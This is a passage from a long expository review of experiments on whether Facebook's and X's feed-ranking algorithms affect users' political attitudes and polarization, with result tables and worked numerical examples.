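Finally, most American adults have heard the arguments about guns and the minimum wage many times. People may be easier to move on an issue they first meet in their feed, because they have no settled opinion to return to. It may be relevant that both significant effects concerned the minimum wage, the less partisan of the two issues. Liu and colleagues decided against testing white nationalism or vaccine scepticism because doing so might have done participants real harm, so the best experiments on the rabbit hole do not cover the subjects that made people worry about it.

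## Facebook with less like-minded content

Liu and colleagues used a copy of YouTube because they could not change the real one. For a few months around the 2020 US presidential election, however, Meta let outside researchers change Facebook and Instagram for users who agreed to take part. Seventeen academics worked with Meta's staff. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to agreeable feeds. The researchers cut the content participants saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in participants' political attitudes.

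### Whose posts count as like-minded

Facebook has a classifier that estimates each American user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Nyhan and colleagues treated users above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. They scored pages and groups by the average politics of their audiences. Friends, pages and groups at 0.4 or below counted as liberal sources, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative ones. They called a source "like-minded" if it was on the user's side, "cross-cutting" if it was on the other side, and neither if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

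Like-minded content is a much broader category than agreeable items, because the label describes a post's source, whatever the post says. For a conservative user, a conservative aunt's photo of a cake is like-minded content, and so is her complaint about a Republican senator. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included everything else because even an apolitical post can remind people which side they belong to.

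In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, which amounts to nearly 48 million of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month. People who used Facebook every day had much the same mix as everyone else.

### What replaced the missing posts

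The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 users. For a random half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources. The researchers used the strongest demotion that, in a pre-test, did not leave some people with nearly empty feeds. The table gives the approximate number of posts the average participant saw each day. The figures for the last two kinds of source are calculated from the published percentages.

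| Source | Ordinary feed | Like-minded sources demoted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 | 92 | −51 |
| Cross-cutting | 55 | 71 | +16 |
| Neither | 69 | 92 | +23 |
| All | 267 | 255 | −12 |

Cross-cutting posts replaced less than a third of the like-minded ones that disappeared. Facebook fills most of the feed from accounts the user already follows, and few of those have opposing political views. The demotion also reduced uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, and posts from repeat sources of misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%. It had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook.

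Participants in the treated group engaged less with like-minded sources in total but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. They were less likely than the control group to engage with each cross-cutting post. Nyhan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people seek out agreement whatever the algorithm does. However, the ranking could produce the same pattern even if people didn't seek out agreement. The like-minded posts that still appeared after heavy demotion were probably the ones Facebook expected the user to like most, while the extra cross-cutting posts came from further down the ranking.

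### How small the effects must have been

After the election, in November and December, participants answered questions that the researchers combined into eight main measures. Two were affective polarization and ideological extremity. Three measured how consistently people's ideology matched their positions on issues, their views of social and political groups, and their votes and ratings of candidates. The other three covered partisan beliefs about election misconduct and outcomes, views of the electoral system, and respect for election norms.

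Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and an additional analysis ruled out effects larger than 0.1 on those seven. An effect of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people by about four places. The eighth estimate, for votes and ratings of candidates, was less precise, at 0.056 (range 0.001 to 0.111). It suggested that people who saw less from their own side were more consistent, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts, but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. None of 272 subgroup comparisons was significant either.

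The change in the feed was large enough to rule out some accounts of how people learn from it. Participants saw about 88 more like-minded than cross-cutting posts a day on the ordinary feed, and the demotion reduced this surplus to about 21. If 7% of posts from every kind of source were political, the treated group's surplus of political posts fell by four to five a day, or by more than 200 before the middle of the November survey. The trusting reader in the first section went from 60% to 97% confidence after ten items with a surplus of eight. Real users evidently do not treat each post as fresh, reliable evidence. They may discount posts from their own side, have heard the arguments before, or hold to their earlier opinions.

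Facebook is also only one of people's sources, and Nyhan and colleagues point out that even a large change in the feed may be a small change in everything a person reads, watches and hears. They found little sign that participants made up for the missing posts elsewhere. Participants' reported use of like-minded news outlets outside Facebook changed by less than 0.07 standard deviations.

### The newest posts first

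The demotion was an artificial change, so it cannot show how much like-minded content Facebook's ranking normally adds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. Its sample was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The table lists its Facebook results, taken from *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), beside Nyhan's.

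| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Ranked, like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

Compared with the chronological feed, ranking raised the share of like-minded content by 5.6 percentage points and the share of cross-cutting content by 2 points. Among posts from sources with a clear political leaning, 72% were like-minded on each feed. Ranking apparently favoured sources with a political leaning over those without one, but didn't change the balance between the two sides, which was set by the user's choice of friends and pages.

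For political posts alone, the result is the opposite. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a critique of the project's findings on segregation, supplementary results from Guess's team show that ranking reduced political content from like-minded sources. On this evidence, Facebook's recommender did not favour agreeable political posts in 2020 compared with the chronological feed.

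The critique mainly targets a companion paper that tracked political news among 208 million American users and concluded that ranking and sharing both increased segregation. That paper measured segregation as how much more conservative the audience was for a typical conservative's news than for a typical liberal's. The result depends on whether researchers count audiences by website or by page. Suppose YouTube hosts two videos with audiences of equal size, one 90% conservative and the other 90% liberal. Segregation is zero when counted by website, because the combined audience is evenly mixed, but 0.64 when each video is counted separately. If a ranking replaced such videos with equally one-sided articles from partisan sites, segregation would seem to increase when counted by website but not when counted by page. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reports that Facebook's ranking made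 no difference to segregation counted by page, and argues that this is the better measure.

The chronological feed changed other things more. It raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and moved some of that time to other platforms, including TikTok and YouTube. Iyer's figure of a 73% fall in time spent looks like a misreading of a companion study, in which the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's two academic leaders, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people with a chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more. They therefore replaced some of their time on one ranked feed with time on others.

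None of this had a significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which lowered the share of like-minded content from 53.7% to 51.1%. It also found no effect on polarization.

Together, the two main experiments limit how much the ranking could have changed attitudes through like-minded content over those three months. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded content by 17.5 percentage points, about three times what the ranking adds to a chronological feed, and ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight measures. If attitudes respond in proportion, the content added by the ranking changed them by less than about 0.04 standard deviations.

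### Offering people the other side's news

Removing posts from users' own side mostly replaced them with neutral ones. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a more direct change by adding news from the other side. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements. Levy invited a random third to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and another third to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. The rest received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, and after that Facebook and the participants behaved as usual.

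The offers had a strong effect on what people saw and a weaker one on what they read. Getting the liberal offer instead of the conservative one shifted the slant of the news in people's feeds by 36% of the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group. It shifted the slant of the news sites they visited by 14% of the corresponding gap. Political opinions, which Levy measured two months later with 20 questions on issues and politicians in the news, shifted by no more than 0.8% of the gap.

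The offers did affect feelings towards the parties. People offered opposing outlets ended up 0.03 standard deviations less affectively polarized than people offered outlets from their own side. Levy estimates the difference at 0.06 standard deviations for those who subscribed. On the 100-degree feeling thermometer, these effects are 0.58 and 0.96 degrees. The thermometer result alone is significant only at the 10% level. The result is clearer for the combined index, which also includes questions such as how upset people would be if their child married a supporter of the other party.

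Levy's finding is compatible with Nyhan's. An effect of 0.03 is well within the range that the 2020 experiment could not rule out, and Levy's participants received news from the other side rather than mostly neutral posts. Most of the effect came from the opposing outlets, and there was little sign that extra news from people's own side made them more hostile. That last comparison is shaky because control participants were more likely to complete the final survey than participants in either treated group.

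### How Levy measured the filtering

In the two weeks after the offers, people with an offer of outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from those outlets, while people with an offer of opposing outlets saw only 31. Part of the reason is that fewer people accepted the opposing outlets, 48% compared with 59%. But if that were the only difference, the 31 posts would have become about 38. To explain the rest, Levy split exposure into three factors:

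posts seen = new subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts viewed

The second factor, the share of the feed that each subscription fills, reflects the algorithm. Suppose people offered outlets from the opposing side take an average of 1.5 subscriptions, each subscription fills 0.6% of the feed, and they view 2,300 posts. They would see about 21 posts from the new outlets. If the figures for people offered outlets from their own side are 2 subscriptions, 1% and 2,400 posts, they would see 48. If only one factor changed at a time, the first group would see about 7 more posts with 2 subscriptions, about 14 more if each subscription filled 1% of the feed, and about 1 more if they viewed 2,400 posts. The algorithm matters most in this invented example, followed by the number of subscriptions and then the number of posts viewed. Levy found the same order in the real data.

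This estimate depends on the random offers. Levy used only the differences in subscriptions that the offers caused, and found that a new opposing outlet got less space in the feed than a new outlet from the user's own side. A conservative who follows *The New York Times* unprompted, by contrast, is probably unusually interested in it, clicks on it often, and so gets plenty of its posts. In the control group, where people had chosen all their subscriptions themselves, the news in the feed was no more one-sided than the outlets they followed, so an observer would have concluded that Facebook was not filtering anything.

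Levy does not claim that Facebook ranks posts by whether they match the user's beliefs. The filtering grew slightly over time, as it would if people ignored some of the opposing posts and the system adjusted. People offered opposing outlets also seemed to use Facebook a little less, which would give a platform a commercial reason to filter such posts.

Guess's team found slightly more cross-cutting content on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. This can still be consistent with filtering, because the two studies used different baselines. Levy compared opposing outlets with outlets from the user's own side, and studied only new subscriptions to news pages. Guess's team compared entire feeds, including posts from friends. A ranking could demote unfamiliar opposing outlets and still promote posts from a close friend who votes the other way. Facebook may also have changed its ranking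 between 2018 and 2020.

### Warmer feelings, same opinions

According to Levy, people felt warmer towards the other party without moving towards its positions because they learned some of its reasons but did not consider them very important. In this model, an opinion is a weighted average of several beliefs, and supporters of the two parties use different weights.

For example, a Democrat judging new tariffs, one of the issues in the news at the time, might give prices a weight of 0.8 and factory jobs a weight of 0.2. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Democrat rates the tariffs −1 for their effect on prices and 0 for jobs, for an overall opinion of −0.8. After some weeks of *The Wall Street Journal* and Fox News, the rating for jobs rises to 0.5. The Democrat's opinion moves only to −0.7, but the opinion of a Republican with the same ratings and the opposite weights would have moved from −0.2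 to 0.2. The Democrat, who used to think the tariffs were a bad idea even by Republican priorities, can now see why Republicans would support them.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The largest effect was on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view, and the opposing outlets changed how people felt about the other party rather than their own. Levy found no strong effect on factual knowledge and no significant change in how extreme people thought the parties were. The result on knowledge counts slightly against an explanation based on learning, although a news quiz would not necessarily show that someone had understood an argument.

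Levy also considers why Bail and colleagues found a backlash when they paid people on Twitter to keep following accounts that shared messages from the other side's opinion leaders. In Levy's study, by contrast, people who disliked an outlet could refuse it, scroll past it or unsubscribe, so the people most likely to be annoyed by it probably saw little of it.

How much Facebook's news mix adds to hostility again depends on what it is compared with. Levy roughly estimates that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap between the parties by 3.94 degrees. If people saw only as much opposing news on Facebook as they find on news sites elsewhere, the gap would narrow by 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. The second estimate is a better guide to Facebook's contribution, because most people do not read balanced news anywhere. Between 1996 and 2016, the gap in the United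 States grew by 4 to 11 degrees, depending on the survey sample.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

Levy cites a more drastic experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in which people gave up Facebook for a month in the autumn of 2018. Their thermometer gap fell by 2.09 degrees, but the change was not statistically significant. Levy notes that swapping a few subscriptions reduced the gap by almost half as much, though both estimates are too uncertain for the comparison to mean much.

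The 2020 project repeated the test on a larger scale. Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, both economists at Stanford, led an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Deactivation had close to zero effect on affective polarization and on polarization over issues.

Deactivating a Facebook account removes the ranking and all posts at once, whether like-minded, opposing or unrelated to politics. If like-minded posts raise hostility and opposing posts lower it, the two effects could cancel out and produce a null result. Nyhan's experiment makes large hidden effects of this kind less likely, because it changed the mix of posts while people stayed on Facebook. People who deactivate also keep talking to friends who still use Facebook, so deactivation does not show what the country would be like without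 the platform.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

The ordinary feed in these experiments was somewhat unusual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the study to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's team had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the months after election day.

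This matters most for the claim that ranking protects people from bad sources. Guess's team found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share of such content by 24% for the whole experiment, the ranked feed would still have shown about 22% less without them. The changes were probably in place for only part of the experiment. If they began on election day, 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the corrected figure is about 32%. Both estimates are rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has not published the timing of most of the changes.

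Guess and colleagues wrote that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat is not enough when the control condition itself changes partway through. They have a point about the results for content. The changes cast less doubt on the result for attitudes, because random assignment still makes the two groups comparable and the first survey after the election began on 4 November, when most of what participants had seen probably predated the changes. But Meta was making the comparison feed safer and later reversed the changes, so its usual feed might have done more harm.

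The episode also revived questions about Meta's part in the research. The company could not block publication, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta did not pay them. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent. According to Iyer, Wagner also concluded that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers." Such influence is more likely to have affected which changes the team tested than the results of the comparisons. Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a platform could quietly improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching, since companies do not have to announce such changes.

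### Three months, after years of use

Small effects can matter if they last. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, an independent evaluation of the 2020 studies, notes that altering the feed changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations after about a month and a half. It compares this with a national increase of 1.1 standard deviations. If a feed added 0.03 every six or seven weeks and none of it faded, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. But these experiments, like the shorter ones on news and YouTube, cannot show how much of an effect lasts. The evaluation concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization, though it adds that there are other reasons to doubt that it has.

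Randomized trials also cannot detect effects that reach everyone at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that they suit individual outcomes but are a poor way to find the causes of society-wide ones such as polarization. About one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users took part in Nyhan's experiment. Nearly all of their friends were still using the ordinary feed, so the experiment would miss the change in supply that Clementson describes.

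Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge another problem. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and the two may not have equal and opposite effects. Someone who has used Facebook for ten years might know all ten of the common arguments for their side of an issue and two against, giving them a belief balance of 8. Seeing the ten less often doesn't make them forget any, so their balance stays at 8. For a newcomer who has heard none of the arguments, the same difference between feeds could determine which ones they learn first. An experiment on long-standing users would then find no effect, even if the feed had strongly shaped their opinions years earlier. There is some precedent for this asymmetry, since an experiment on X found that switching its algorithm on and switching it off had unequal effects.

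If this were the explanation, the demotion should have affected young people and new Facebook users more than others. Nyhan and colleagues looked for both patterns and found neither. That counts against the idea, but not decisively, because by the autumn of 2020 even someone new to Facebook had heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump elsewhere.

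## X's algorithm switched on and off

The Facebook experiments took posts, or the ranking itself, away from people who had used the ranked feed for years. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers could also test the effect of turning ranking on, because a minority of users had already chosen the chronological "Following" tab over the ranked "For you" tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one tab or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative views on current issues than people who stayed on the chronological one. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

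### Four groups of users

YouGov recruited the participants, who all said they used X at least several times a month. At the first survey, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and offered $2.50 for keeping to it and completing a second survey. About half of the participants therefore had to switch feeds, while the rest stayed on the same one. The table shows how the four groups answered the second survey.

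| Feed before, and what happened | Participants | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched to ranked | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked, stayed | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, switched to chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

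Randomisation makes the people who switched feeds comparable with those who started on the same feed and stayed. But users had chosen their starting feeds themselves, so those who started on the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who started on the ranked feed.

### Switching on

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). This was scored from 0 to 1 in steps of one third, so the difference is equivalent to one person in seven moving up one step. Those who switched were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

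Gauthier and colleagues then combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Dolan (2026) reports in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the study's co-author Philine Widmer called the effects small by convention but pointed out that they took only seven weeks to appear.

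The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so the "shift" is a difference between two randomly assigned groups. Nobody can tell how far any one person moved or from where.

Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. The estimated effect on a combined measure of the two was −0.004 standard deviations, and its published P-value implies an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the media researcher Judith Möller calls this typical, since media change which issues people find important more readily than they change stable attachments such as party identification. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) adds that such identities might take much longer than several weeks to change.

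### Switching off

For people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one, the overall index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the change would have been −0.12. The groups used to test switching off were three times as large as those used to test switching on, so the study had a better chance of detecting an effect.

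The asymmetry between the two groups is unlikely to be chance, because the estimates are about 2.9 standard errors away from being equal and opposite. This comparison is needed because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not by themselves show that the effects differ. The asymmetry is also one possible explanation for why Guess and colleagues found no political effects when they switched off Facebook's ranking.

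### Follows that outlast the ranking

To find out how the ranking changed what people saw, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each tab. They collected 268,532 posts from each feed and used the language model Llama 3 to label them. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed, and news organisations supplied 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

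Some participants responded by following the activists. Among the 2,387 people who shared their account names, switching the algorithm on raised the conservative share of the accounts they followed by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31), and the share of conservative activists by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Switching it off did not change whom people followed.

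If the ranked feed introduces a user to an account and the user follows it, that account's posts appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared the chronological tabs of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with the tabs of those who had not. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the first group (2.6 to 15.5), a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

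That is a large change for seven weeks. A user who follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 15 of them conservative, would have to follow about 12 more conservative accounts to get from 15% to 24%. Fewer would be enough if activists post more often than other people, which seems likely.

The accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has already followed the activists they liked there, so their chronological feed contains much of the same political material. The saved feeds support this explanation. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative posts by 0.35 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.64), but switching it off did not change the share significantly. These figures come from only 599 people, of whom perhaps 140 had started on the chronological feed.

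No participant in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release for the journal that published the study, states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. But the participants whose opinions differed were still assigned to the ranked feed when they took the second survey. Those who left the ranked feed were a different group, with years of earlier exposure that the study did not measure. A direct test would have returned the users who were newly given the ranked feed to the chronological one and surveyed them again some weeks later.

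Opinions might also last without the new follows, because people can remember arguments after the posts stop. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the people who switch back. If the follows matter, the opinions of that half should drift back further.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in the Facebook deactivation experiments, which removed both the ranking and the accounts people followed. In 2020, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. This support is weak because the result comes from another platform and could have arisen by chance.

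### More posts, or different posts

People who switched to the ranked feed were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X (0.7 to 9.7), and their overall engagement was 0.14 standard deviations higher. Some of the difference in opinions could therefore come from reading more posts, as it did for the language-model agents that discussed remote work, rather than from reading a more conservative mix.

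The effects on opinion remained when the researchers controlled for how much people used X during the experiment. This check is rough because the assigned feed itself influenced how much people used X, so heavy users on one feed and heavy users on the other are no longer randomly assigned groups.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the effects seem to work through engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. On this view, X's ranking promoted whatever drew attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. This plausibly explains why the posts appeared, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from a deliberate preference for conservative posts. Either way, something readers saw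 must have influenced them.

### Conservative posts for both camps

A recommender with an agreeable-item bias should show Democrats more liberal posts and Republicans more conservative ones. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts for both camps:

| Users | Conservative share, chronological feed | Conservative share, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

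Llama 3 labelled every political post either liberal or conservative. By those labels, the agreeable share of Democrats' political posts fell from 94.6% in the chronological feed to 90.7% in the ranked feed. This fits newer research described in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026). The agreeable share presumably rose for Republicans, but the published figure combines them with Independents, who may lean either way.

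The ranking's tilt had little to do with most of what either side saw. More than 90% of the political posts a Democrat saw on either feed were liberal, mainly because of whom that person followed.

The ranking did, however, have an agreeable-item bias for posts by activists, since in both camps it promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly. The two findings are compatible even for Democrats. Suppose a Democrat's chronological feed has 44 liberal and 2.5 conservative posts in every 100, and the ranking adds four posts by liberal activists and one by a conservative activist. The additions favour the Democrat's own side by four to one, but the conservative share of political posts rises from 5.4% to 6.8% because the chronological feed had so few conservative posts.

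The demotion of news organisations explains little of the overall tilt, because liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half of their share of the feed. Posts from liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and posts from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%.

### Who moved

Attitudes changed mainly among Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly differed between the feeds, even though the conservative share of their feeds rose more. This could be biased assimilation, in which people accept messages they already lean toward and discount the rest.

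Counting posts makes this conclusion less certain. Political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the ranked one. If those figures held for both camps, the ranking added about 2.2 conservative and 1.5 liberal posts per 100 for Democrats, and about 2.8 conservative and 0.9 liberal posts for Republicans and Independents. The balance of posts would then have shifted toward the conservative side about three times as far for Republicans and Independents as for Democrats. Republicans and Independents would therefore have moved further even if all readers gave every post the same weight.

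The difference between the camps is uncertain. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and if they divided by party like the whole sample, about 650 were Republicans or Independents, split between two groups. Gauthier and colleagues say the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Hardly any Democrats on either feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, so a mild shift among them would barely have shown in their answers to that question.

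The Democrats on X mostly kept their existing views and showed no sign of a backlash like the one Bail and colleagues found among Republicans.

If that pattern is real, the ranking did increase one kind of polarization. Republicans and Independents made up 54% of the sample, so if the average effect of 0.12 standard deviations came entirely from them, they would have shifted by about 0.23. The gap between their average position and the Democrats' would have grown by the same amount, although feelings toward the parties stayed the same.

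It would still be a shift in one direction, whereas most of the models produce a spread in both. Moving right makes a Republican more extreme but makes an Independent who began slightly left of centre more moderate. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for a ranking that amplifies both sides. Such a ranking could in principle push each side outward, if people respond mainly to posts from their own side.

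### People who had turned the ranking off

In 2023, users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so differed from other users. They were slightly older and more likely to be white (82%, compared with 77%) and to have a college education (63%, compared with 56%). They also used X more often and relied on it more for news.

These differences cannot create a false effect of switching the algorithm on, because both groups in that comparison had made the same choice. They could help explain why switching it on and switching it off had different effects. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to resemble the other on recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting does not account for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. People who dislike having their feed chosen for them might respond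 to a ranked feed differently from people who never changed the default.

Most of the chronological users had probably used the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and made it the default. For those users, the seven weeks were a return to it, and some may already have been following accounts it had suggested. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain that the study provides no information about people new to the platform.

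For most participants, the researchers also had to rely on self-reports of which feed they used. In the second survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could see the feed setting of people with the browser extension, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. People who ignored their assignment made the two groups more alike, so they are more likely to have reduced a measured effect than to have created one.

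Möller found it striking that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often. The difference was small (22.7% compared with 20.9%) and not significant at the usual 5% level. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them.

### Seven weeks against several years

Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. In the table of the four groups, people who had switched on the ranked feed gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had used it all along: 42.5% and 43.3% on Republican priorities, 25.2% and 23.4% on the Trump investigations, and 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky. This hints that the effect slows over time, since the long-term users should have been far more conservative if it kept growing at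 its initial rate.

This would fit Rossi and colleagues' model, in which opinion shifts mostly early and then settles. But the comparison is between groups that had chosen different feeds. Long-term users of the ranked feed might have been more liberal than the chronological users if neither group had ever seen a ranked feed, in which case the effect is larger than their similar answers suggest. The questions were also about 2023 news, and nobody could have formed an opinion on those investigations many years earlier.

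In *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, Stieler quotes the researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen as saying that studying long-term effects would require much larger field experiments. These would need either cooperation from the platforms, which Lorenz-Spreen doubts they will give, or large independent platforms built for research.

A longer experiment would also have to account for changes to X itself. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the study began, but the feed's conservative tilt predated him. The Australian media researcher Timothy Graham cites a 2022 study, from before the takeover, which found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Graham and Mark Andrejevic later found that views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than progressive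 ones from then on.

By January 2026, X had moved to a ranking model based on Grok, its owner's AI system. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that any political preference would now come from what the model has learned about attention rather than from written rules. X did not publish the training data or the final model, so researchers cannot tell from the code whether today's ranking leans the way it did in 2023.

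## X and the selection of posts that provoke

People reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they like, and X's ranking has given a lot of weight to the chance that a user will reply to a post. The feed could therefore fill up with the other side's most irritating posts instead of agreeable ones.

Researchers had linked hostility to engagement before X published any of its ranking code. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that a post being about opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. The pattern may not hold everywhere. According to *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, Ukrainians on Facebook and Twitter engaged more with messages of solidarity than with hostility towards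 Russians after the 2022 invasion. People who share an attack on their opponents presumably agree with it, so these findings can't show whether engagement ranking brings people more posts from the other side.

### Nineteen values, two feeds

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X promotes posts that match its users' values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user answered a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and following rules. A browser extension then saved their "Following" and "For you" feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

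The researchers studied only posts from accounts the user followed, because they could see both which of these posts were available and which ones the ranking picked. They estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion. X favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and demoted posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

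To compare this with what users said they valued, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's place in one list and its place in the other. ρ is 1 if the two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Among four of the values, for example, X promoted rule-following most, then tradition, then nature, then caring. A user who puts caring first, then nature, then tradition, then rule-following has the reverse order, so ρ = −1. For the same ranking by X and a user who puts tradition first, then caring, then rule-following, then nature, the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 0.

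The next table gives the average correlations for all 19 values.

| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Available from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

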